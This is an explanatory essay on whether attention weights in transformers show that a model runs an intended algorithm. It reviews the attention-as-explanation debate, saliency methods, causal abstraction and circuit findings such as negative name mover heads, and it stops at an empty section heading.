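# Whether attention weights on task-relevant tokens are evidence that a transformer runs the intended algorithm

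## What do attention weights measure, and what is it to run an algorithm?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of symbols, such as a sentence or a line of code, by passing information between positions in the sequence through an operation called attention. Most current large language models are transformers. For every pair of positions, attention produces a number between 0 and 1 that can be inspected. This number, the attention weight, is the second position's share of what the first reads. The table of all these weights for one input is called an attention map and is usually drawn as a heat map. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, suggested that attention could also make models easier to interpret.

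People are most inclined to infer an algorithm from an attention map when the task has a known solution. Suppose a model adds two numbers, and each time it writes a digit of the sum, its attention weights are high on the digits that a person using the school method would add at that step. Whether this shows that the model uses the school method depends on what an attention weight measures and what it means for a network to run an algorithm.

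### How a transformer moves information

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) and supplies information about the token's position in the sequence. Each position then has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at a position into a prediction, which in a language model is of the next token.

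An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. Roughly, the query encodes what the position is looking for, the key what a position has on offer, and the value what it passes on when another position reads from it. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with the key of each position it may read from, divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results are the attention weights. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all positions at once:

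Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Dividing by √d keeps the scores small enough for training to work well.

Suppose a position can read from five positions, and after the division one scores 4 and the others score 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the first gets a weight of 54.6/58.6, or about 0.93, and each of the others gets about 0.017. The weights always sum to 1, so more attention to one token means less to the rest. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a position the head can read from, so "not attending" to a token normally means attending to it very little.

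Language models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask. For each position, the mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes their weights zero, so the position can't use information from later tokens. Encoders, which are transformers that process a whole input at once, have no such mask.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, as Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues point out in *Attend or Perish* (2025). The feed-forward network after each attention layer transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. Normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, also works on one position at a time. So if a token at position 3 affects the model's output at position 8, some head in some layer must have carried information from position 3, either directly to position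 8 or through other positions. This is the best reason to take attention maps seriously. However, a map shows only where a head reads from, which Elhage and colleagues stress is separable from what the head moves.

### Reversing a string

Reversal makes a good running example because everyone knows how to do it. Given "a b c d", the model should write "d c b a". For a language model the complete sequence is

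a b c d = d c b a

which has nine tokens, the equals sign marking the end of the input. The model predicts the first output letter from position 5, where the equals sign stands, and the other three from positions 6, 7 and 8, where its own earlier output stands.

Each output letter depends on a single input letter. If "a" changes to "x", only the last letter of the answer should change. From here on, a token is called relevant to an output letter if its content can change the correct answer there, so "a" is relevant to the last letter and "b", "c" and "d" are not. In an attention map with a row for each reading position and a column for each position it can read from, a reader would therefore expect row 5 to have nearly all its weight in column 4, on "d", row 6 in column 3, row 7 in column 2 and row 8 in column 1. These cells form a bright diagonal that runs down and to the left, and the rest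 of these rows is dark. For a string of n letters, position t should read from position 2n + 1 − t. The model has to read from further back for each successive output letter, here 1, 3, 5 and then 7 positions. For the last letter, the distance is 19 positions in a ten-letter string and 99 in a fifty-letter string, which is one reason why long strings are a hard test for a model trained on short ones.

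Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, wrote this procedure as a program of two lines in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror what a transformer can do. One line pairs every position with the position at the opposite end of the string, and the other fetches the tokens. They worked with encoders, so all the output letters appear at once and the map for "a b c d" is a four-by-four square with the mirror diagonal filled in. (Language models need a causal version of such programs, which *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes as a significantly different kind of programming.)

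They also trained four encoders with two layers and one head per layer on the task. The best reached 99.99% accuracy, and on an example input its second-layer head showed the mirror diagonal, matching the program. Its first-layer head favoured the last position, whereas the program's first layer spreads its attention evenly over the string to compute the length.

UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 6 (JAX): Transformers and Multi-Head Attention*, a teaching notebook from the University of Amsterdam, draws a bolder conclusion from a similar picture: "Hence, it actually does what we intended it to do". Its encoder has one layer and one head, reverses sequences of 16 digits with 100% test accuracy, and attends to the mirror position and, to some extent, the positions around it. The notebook limits this reading to very simple models, and a model with a single head does have little else to inspect. But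 all the training and test sequences had the same length, so the model could give the same answers using sixteen memorised pairs of positions, without computing the length of its input. Whether that would count as what "we intended" depends on whether the intended algorithm must also handle other lengths.

### Three meanings of running an algorithm

In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) repeat the usual definition of an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations for turning inputs into outputs. They also borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes (here, the reversed string), the steps by which it computes it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. The intended algorithm belongs to the second level. It is the procedure that the task's designer expects, and it gives the right answer on every valid input. People who say that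 a model "runs" this algorithm can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the last.

The least demanding is that the model gives right answers on inputs like those it was trained on (in-distribution inputs). In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small transformers to reverse strings of a's and b's whose lengths fell in a narrow band, such as 31 to 40 letters. The models were perfect or nearly perfect within the band but failed as soon as the strings were longer. They also failed on shorter strings, although models trained to copy strings often managed those. A model that can reverse 35 letters but not 25 is hardly reversing strings in the ordinary sense. These reversal models had only one layer, though, fewer than the two in the RASP solution, and a deeper model might do better.

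On a stricter reading, running an algorithm requires giving the right answer on every valid input. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) opens with "An algorithm is correct on inputs of every size". Nobody can check infinitely many strings, so researchers test models out of distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, usually in length. Spiegel and colleagues trained models to reverse strings of 1 to 10 characters and tested them on strings of 11 to 50. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) treats this kind of test as a sharp way to tell an algorithm from a shortcut that works only at certain lengths.

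*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tested models trained on sequences of at most 16 tokens to output, at every position, the token three places earlier. At length 48, a model whose position scheme encodes the distance between tokens still had perfect accuracy. A model that learned a separate vector for each absolute position fell to 37% overall, though it stayed accurate at the positions it was trained on. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports a similar finding.

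Even if a model gave the right answer on every input, we would not know how it gets those answers. One example is the reversal task, restricted to strings in which no letter occurs twice. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translated a language model trained on this task into a readable program with 99% accuracy. The program contains a lookup of the previous token and a lookup of positions that hold the same token. Together, these permit a method different from the mirror rule. Each input position first stores the letter before it. After writing "d", the method finds "d" in the input and writes the letter stored there, "c". This is always right when no letter repeats, and it doesn't require counting positions. In its attention map, the row that predicts "c" has its bright cell on the input "d", one column to the right of where a reader would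 look for it.

The most demanding sense therefore concerns the steps. It requires that the intermediate states of the network correspond causally to the intermediate steps of the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop a precise version. Early philosophical accounts asked only for some mapping between the states of a physical system and the states of a computation, and critics objected that such mappings come too cheaply. Geiger and colleagues require the mapping to hold under interventions as well, that is, when someone reaches into the system and changes a part of it. In a slightly simplified notation, the condition is

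τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the resulting values of all variables, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting values must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

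For reversal, the mirror rule has an internal variable, the position to read from next. If we think a particular activation carries this variable, we can test that when the model is about to write "d" by overwriting the activation with the value it has when the model is about to read from position 2. If the model runs the mirror rule and the activation carries the variable, the model should now write "b". If it still writes "d", that activation does not carry the variable, regardless of what the attention map showed.

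Such a correspondence can also hold for only some inputs. A model might carry out exactly the intended steps on ten letters but fail on fifty. It would then run the algorithm in the causal sense over a limited range, without meeting the requirement that it give right answers everywhere. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) describes something close to this in a model trained on chains of arithmetic. With two or three steps, the model formed the intermediate results internally, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two were visible.

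### What people infer from the maps

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. They illustrate the difference with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the more convincing highlights accompany the correct answers, but the highlights don't reflect how the model decides.

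They also warn against judging faithfulness by human-made labels, since these encode what the model should do. The warning applies to the mirror diagonal, which comes from our own idea of how to reverse a string. It also applies to reference attention maps, which mark the tokens that a solver program needs for each output. An attention map that matches either is plausible more or less by definition. In 2019 researchers were already disputing whether attention maps are faithful, and there is still no agreed test. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, whose results can vary between tasks and models.

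Three claims about attention maps are easy to run together:

- Attention on the relevant tokens shows that the model runs the intended algorithm.
- A lack of attention on the relevant tokens shows that it does not.
- Attention on irrelevant tokens shows that the model is unreliable.

The Amsterdam notebook makes the inference in the first line. Spiegel and colleagues make the other two, with different degrees of confidence, when they list the limitations of their work. They assume that a model which robustly executes the correct algorithm attends only to relevant tokens, but concede that a model may also attend to other tokens and still be robust, provided those tokens do not significantly change the attention layer's output. They maintain, however, that a model which does not attend to the relevant tokens at all does not represent the correct algorithm.

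None of the claims implies another. If a lack of attention rules out the algorithm, then attention is necessary for running it but may be far from sufficient. Each claim also depends on what "runs" means, because an attention map describes one input while the intended algorithm covers all of them. The claims can also support opposing conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose that, when the model is about to write the first letter of "d c b a", a head puts 0.6 of its weight on "d" and spreads 0.4 over "a", "b", "c" and the equals sign. The 0.6 is evidence for the algorithm if the first claim is right, and the 0.4 is evidence against the model's reliability if the third one is.

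## Do attention weights explain a model's predictions?

The dispute over attention maps began with classifiers, models that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. Researchers wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction, and had no particular algorithm in mind for the task. Many of them highlighted the words with the highest attention weights as the answer. Three papers from 2019 tested this practice and reached different conclusions.

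Most of the models in the dispute were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. The weights can be shown as a heat map over the words, but the hidden state for a word can contain information about any other word in the text.

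### The case against

If attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to different predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested both expectations on sentiment, news topics, diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, question answering, and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

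They compared how attention ranks the words in an input with how two other measures rank them. The gradient of the output with respect to a word measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in that word. Leave-one-out measures how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when they agree on none.

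On the IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two order about 68% of word pairs the same way. On 20 Newsgroups, where the model separates hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was only about 0.1. Jain and Wallace then replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word on its own, and τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect that the BiLSTM lowers τ because attention is computed from its hidden states, which may draw on the whole text, while the heat map assigns each weight to a single word.

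Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including pairs in which neither word matters and the order is noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and that attention might still agree with the other measures on the few most important words. But noise should lower all the correlations alike, and on average gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises a more basic objection from Neely and colleagues. Testing one method by its agreement with another assumes that the other is nearly ideal, and they found little correlation among a range of methods. A low τ therefore shows that at least one of the two rankings is wrong, but not which.

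In their other test, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states and shuffled the attention weights among the words, 100 times for each text. In many texts the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within a small margin (0.01 for classification). The weights they found often differed by close to the maximum possible amount. In one negative review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste". An alternative set of weights favoured "was" and gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible. The main exception was the diabetes task, where changing the weights changed the prediction for patients with the disease, probably because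 a few words in their records are strong signals.

One of their question-answering examples, which Chaszczewicz reproduces, comes closer to a task with a known procedure. The text has one sentence saying that John travelled to the garden and another saying that Sandra did, and the question is where Sandra is. The trained model attends to "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. Moving the weight to "garden" in the sentence about John leaves the output almost the same, which isn't very surprising because the hidden states of two identical words are likely to be similar. So on this text, the model can read from the wrong sentence and still answer correctly. Testing whether it depends on reading from the right one would require a text in which John goes somewhere else.

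In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to the final layer, whatever those states contain. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible answers. Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again.

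Removing the most attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in roughly 84 to 90% of texts, even though these models typically had ten sentences or fewer to attend to. This is partly because texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

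Serrano and Smith then removed items in order from the highest attention weight to the lowest until the decision changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. They also removed items in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model whose encoder mixes information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models that attended over hundreds of words, the decision often didn't change until a large share of the words were removed.

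The encoder mattered here too. Decisions changed after fewer removals when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words. With no encoder, attention generally ranked items as well as gradients did, or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion, which Tutek and Šnajder (2020) develop in *Staying True to Your Word*. They argue that the training objective for a classifier does not require each hidden state to retain information about its word, so the link between a word and its attention weight weakens. They added training objectives that strengthen this link, such as a penalty on the distance between a word's vector and its hidden state, and report that these make attention more credible as a faithful explanation.

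Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, identify a different cause, which is that the pattern of weights can itself carry information that later layers use. For example, a model could in principle mark a review as positive by attending to a comma and as negative by attending to a full stop. The weights would then strongly affect the prediction, but they would be a misleading measure of the punctuation's importance.

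### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but had two objections to the experiments with alternative weights.

One objection is that a model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights directly, separately for each text. They therefore didn't show that any trained model would produce such weights, let alone that a single model would do so across a whole dataset.

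The other argument is that an explanation need not be the only one possible. An average IMDB review in their data has 179 tokens, so the model combines 179 weighted states into a single number, and many combinations of weights are bound to give about the same result. The model still used one of those combinations, so in their view attention offers an explanation, and showing that others exist doesn't make it false.

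Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the same kind of BiLSTM, using two-way classification tasks. To check whether the models needed attention at all, they first forced the weights to be equal for all words, retrained, and compared F1 scores (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1). The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of news articles, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. It fell somewhat more on IMDB, from 0.902 to 0.879, and most on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded, "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped both news datasets. This weakens part of the original case, because 20 Newsgroups had produced some of the lowest correlations, and we shouldn't expect shuffled weights to disturb a model much if it does nearly as well with equal weights.

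Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary by chance. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review sentences, the weights stayed similar. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive. But this variation is also a reason to be cautious when reading attention maps, because a map that changes when the same model is retrained may reflect chance in one training run.

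For the third test they built a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and combined its outputs using weights fixed in advance. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model. The table gives the F1 scores, and the adversarial weights in its last row come from the fourth test.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
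|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the BiLSTM's weights were more useful than those the simple network learned for itself. They evidently pick out words that matter for the task, but this doesn't show that those words drove the BiLSTM's own predictions. A weight on "brilliant" can help a different model even if the BiLSTM has spread the same information over many hidden states and would reach the same decision without the hidden state for "brilliant".

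The fourth test was a fairer version of the search for alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model, the adversary, to reproduce the original model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. For each text it minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here ŷₐ and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original model, and αₐ and α_b are their attention weights. TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the predictions are, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does the same for the weights. A larger λ trains the adversary more strongly to attend differently from the original model.

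On IMDB, one such adversary performed as well as the original model, scoring 0.906, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. Yet its attention weights were far from the original's, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. The adversarial weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had set by hand, though, and they mostly did badly in the simple network. On SST and IMDB, they did worse than equal weights. The exception was Anemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original.

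Tutek and Šnajder repeated this test and found it hard to draw conclusions from it. An adversarial model that has to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, is likely to pick up the same patterns in the data, which limits how much its attention can differ. And unless we know which words would make a reasonable explanation, we can't tell whether a very different set of weights is absurd or also reasonable.

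The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the existence of adversarial attention distributions should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. They defend using attention for explanations that only need to be plausible, and they deny that earlier experiments had shown it to be useless. Neither paper found that a BiLSTM's attention map alone establishes why the model made its prediction.

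### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought that the debate had overlooked saliency methods, an obvious alternative to attention. Participants in the debate mostly wanted to tell a model's developers which input words mattered most to a prediction, and saliency methods are designed to do that. Some multiply the gradient for a word by the word's vector, some pass the output score backwards through the network and divide it up at each layer, and others blank out words one by one. These methods typically follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe only one point in it, where each word's state may already include information from other words. Convenience is a weak argument for using attention instead, since computing a gradient takes one extra pass through the network and a line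 of code.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have limits. Blanking out a word produces an input unlike the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. A list of scores is also an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", because it leaves out how the words interact. They consider studying what attention does inside a model worthwhile in its own right.

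They also question whether text classification was the right test, citing Vashishth and colleagues' finding that equal weights substantially damage a translation model, while random weights barely affect text classifiers. But attention can still mislead about which words a model uses. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little weight on certain words while demonstrably relying on them.

For a very small model, the relation between attention and saliency can be worked out exactly. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, did this for a classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear final layer. With a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the vector of token t is

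αₜ · [Wᵥᵀw + (w·(vₜ − o)/√d) Wₖᵀq]

In this formula, αₜ is the attention weight on the token, vₜ is its value vector, o is the head's output and q is the query. Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and w holds the weights of the final layer.

Since αₜ multiplies everything else, a token with almost no attention normally has almost no gradient. This helps explain why attention and gradients correlate at all. But the expression in brackets depends on the final layer, which an attention map doesn't show. A heavily attended token can raise or lower the prediction, depending on w, or contribute nothing if the final layer cancels its value vector. So in this model, very low attention is better evidence that a token doesn't matter than high attention is that it does.

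Lopardo and colleagues proved a similar result for LIME, a method that repeatedly deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts without repeated words, LIME's score for a token is roughly proportional to αₜ(w·vₜ) minus the same product for a placeholder in its position. Unlike an attention weight, this score can be negative. In one of their examples, a sentiment model's average attention was highest on the word "popular", but none of the saliency methods ranked that word first. All the methods rated "questionable" as important, but only LIME and the product of gradient and input showed that it counted against a positive prediction.

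The proofs cover a single layer without the skip connections and non-linear feed-forward layers of a real transformer. For a six-layer classifier, Lopardo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.42 between first-layer attention and LIME scores on one negative review, or 0.67 using the absolute values of the LIME scores. One review is weak evidence, and they give no formula for models of this depth.

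Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention as an explanation in *On explaining with attention matrices*, arguing that the formal arguments against it are incorrect. They isolate a component of the attention matrix, which they call efficient attention, and report that it has a causal role in predictions on tasks that require context. If they are right, attention can explain predictions, but only after this component is extracted from the raw weights.

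### Attention in language models

Language models have many attention layers, so there is no single set of weights to test. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) averaged the weights over all layers and heads, then tested whether the most attended words preserve a prediction better than randomly chosen words do. They used seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

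For each text they keep the top 20% of tokens and either delete the others or replace them with tokens from other texts. They then calculate how much of the original prediction survives:

retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

For example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With only the attended words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. This number means little by itself because other pairs of words might do as well, so Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. If the attended words have higher retention than 46 of these sets, the win rate is 92%. They count a win rate above 60% as faithful and one below 50% as worse than random.

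The table shows the average win rates of attention. In each cell, the first figure is for deletion and the second for replacement.

| Model | SST-2 (short reviews) | IMDB (long reviews) | e-SNLI (inference) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
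| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Attention's win rate exceeds 60% under both procedures in 11 of the 28 combinations and falls below 50% under both in four. Attention does very well for Qwen on long reviews but no better than chance for DeepSeek on news topics. No model exceeds 60% under both procedures on every task, although Qwen misses by less than half a point. The win rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on short reviews, with deletion, it ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts.

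The result can also depend on whether words are deleted or replaced. For Llama 3.2 on the inference task, attention looks highly faithful with deletion but worse than random with replacement. Deletion leaves broken text that rarely appears in the model's input, while replacement words may add signals of their own. Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the two procedures as strong evidence and disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

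They ran the same test on gradients, and the results complicate the advice to prefer saliency methods. With deletion, gradients did worse than random in 14 of 28 combinations, while attention did so in four. On several short reviews, Llama 3.1's gradients highlighted the word "a" rather than the adjectives. This is evidence only against simple gradients, because the main comparison didn't include more elaborate saliency methods.

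In the inference dataset, people marked the words that justify each answer. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether a larger overlap between these words and the most attended ones went with a higher win rate. In the three models they tested, the correlations for attention were between 0.01 and 0.04. With roughly 350 to 460 texts per model, the test could have missed a weak relationship, but not a strong one. An attention map that matched human judgement was no more likely to identify the words that preserved the model's prediction. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model.

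Attention weights can have a high win rate, and so help identify the words behind a model's answers, even when those answers are no better than guesses. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 chose the right answer on the inference task 31% of the time, while guessing among the three options would give about 33%. Its attention still had a win rate of 63.7%, and another prompt gave a win rate of 95.5% at the same accuracy.

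### From important words to algorithms

The results for BiLSTMs don't carry over directly to a transformer that reverses strings or adds numbers. In a BiLSTM, the recurrent encoder had already moved information between words before attention was applied, which is why equal weights often did little harm. A transformer moves information between positions only through attention. If a head attends equally to all the letters of "a b c d", it produces the same mixture whichever letter is due next, and the rest of the network has to determine which one to write. Changing the weights should therefore matter more on such a task than it did on the hockey and baseball task, but this would need to be tested in any given model.

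The mixing that made BiLSTM maps hard to interpret also occurs in transformers, from the second layer on. In the first layer, a head reads vectors that represent single tokens, much as in Jain and Wallace's simple encoder. Later heads read vectors that also contain information earlier layers added from other positions. In those layers, a bright cell in the column for "d" shows that a head read from that position, which may also hold information about "c". An average over all layers, like the one Basu and Chakraborty used, combines weights on both kinds of vectors.

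The larger difference is that the dispute was about which words mattered to a prediction, and even a perfect answer to that would not show which procedure the model used. Suppose a model has to write the last digit of 47 + 38. A model that adds the 7 and the 8 writes 5, and one that multiplies them by mistake writes 6, but both depend on the same two digits. A ranking of tokens by importance could be identical for the two models. It also omits the order of the steps and any intermediate results, such as the carried 1, and, like an attention map, it describes only one input.

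The dispute produced some useful controls. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how it helped move researchers from looking at attention maps to switching off individual heads and measuring the effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler checks also apply to algorithmic tasks. Before taking a mirror diagonal as evidence that a model reverses strings in the intended way, researchers can retrain the model from different starting values to see whether the diagonal comes back, and force that head's attention weights to be equal to see whether accuracy drops.

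## What does an attention weight leave out?

Several steps lie between an attention weight and the model's answer, and each can make a large weight's effect small or a small weight's effect large.

### The value vector

Suppose a head reads from two tokens with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The first token has the value vector (0.1, 0) and the second has (0, 5). The head's output is

0.9 × (0.1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 5) = (0.09, 0.5)

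The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second a vector of length 0.5, so the second contributes more than five times as much even though it gets a ninth as much attention.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the whole product instead of the weight alone. Before a head adds its result to the residual stream, it multiplies the weighted sum by one more learned matrix, W_O. Since this step is linear, it can equally be applied to each token separately, and the output at position i becomes

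yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is the vector at position j, and b_V is a learned constant. The norm-based measure of position j's contribution is the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ).

Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to the encoder BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of f(x) typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average, so the correction is modest for most tokens. The exception was the separator token, which marks the end of each passage. Earlier work had found that BERT gives this token very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. The larger the weight on the separator, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). The large weight and short vector largely cancel, so little information moves from the separator to other tokens.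 Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones but received no less attention, so they contribute less than a map of weights shows.

In a German-to-English translation model, the vectors' norms (their lengths) also matched human word alignments better than the attention weights did. But even a long vector has no effect if later layers don't use its direction, and two long vectors cancel if they point in opposite directions, which can happen in models that match brackets.

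### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues divide each attention head into two circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, determines which tokens the head attends to. The output-value (OV) circuit, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head writes to the residual stream for each token it attends to. An attention map reflects only the QK circuit, so it can't show whether a head that attends to the right answer writes a vector that makes that answer less likely.

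In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found two such heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model scores the right name higher than the other one in 99.3% of cases. To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, then measured the change in the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John".

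Replacing the contributions of three heads made the gap much smaller. These Name Mover Heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy what they attend to. Replacing those of two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer), made the gap larger. These Negative Name Mover Heads also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. If all five heads' attention maps showed a high weight on "Mary", a reader could not tell from the maps which heads raise her score and which lower it. Averaging the maps treats the weights as if they all had the same effect, and measures built on aggregated attention, such as Attn Score, have the same problem.

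Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained. High attention from this head thus indicates that earlier layers already favour a token, not that the head is promoting it.

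An attention weight is never negative, so it doesn't show whether an input supports a prediction or counts against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) removed the most attended input and checked whether the model became more confident in its original answer. This happened for 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of AG News articles and 40% of questions about images. Choosing the top input by multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced the figures to 2%, 3% and 6%. Weighting by vector length did about as badly as raw attention, since lengths are never negative either.

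Many of these inputs may barely matter, because the test counts any rise in confidence, however small. The text models were recurrent and convolutional networks with attention, and transformers were used only for the image questions.

### Attention sinks

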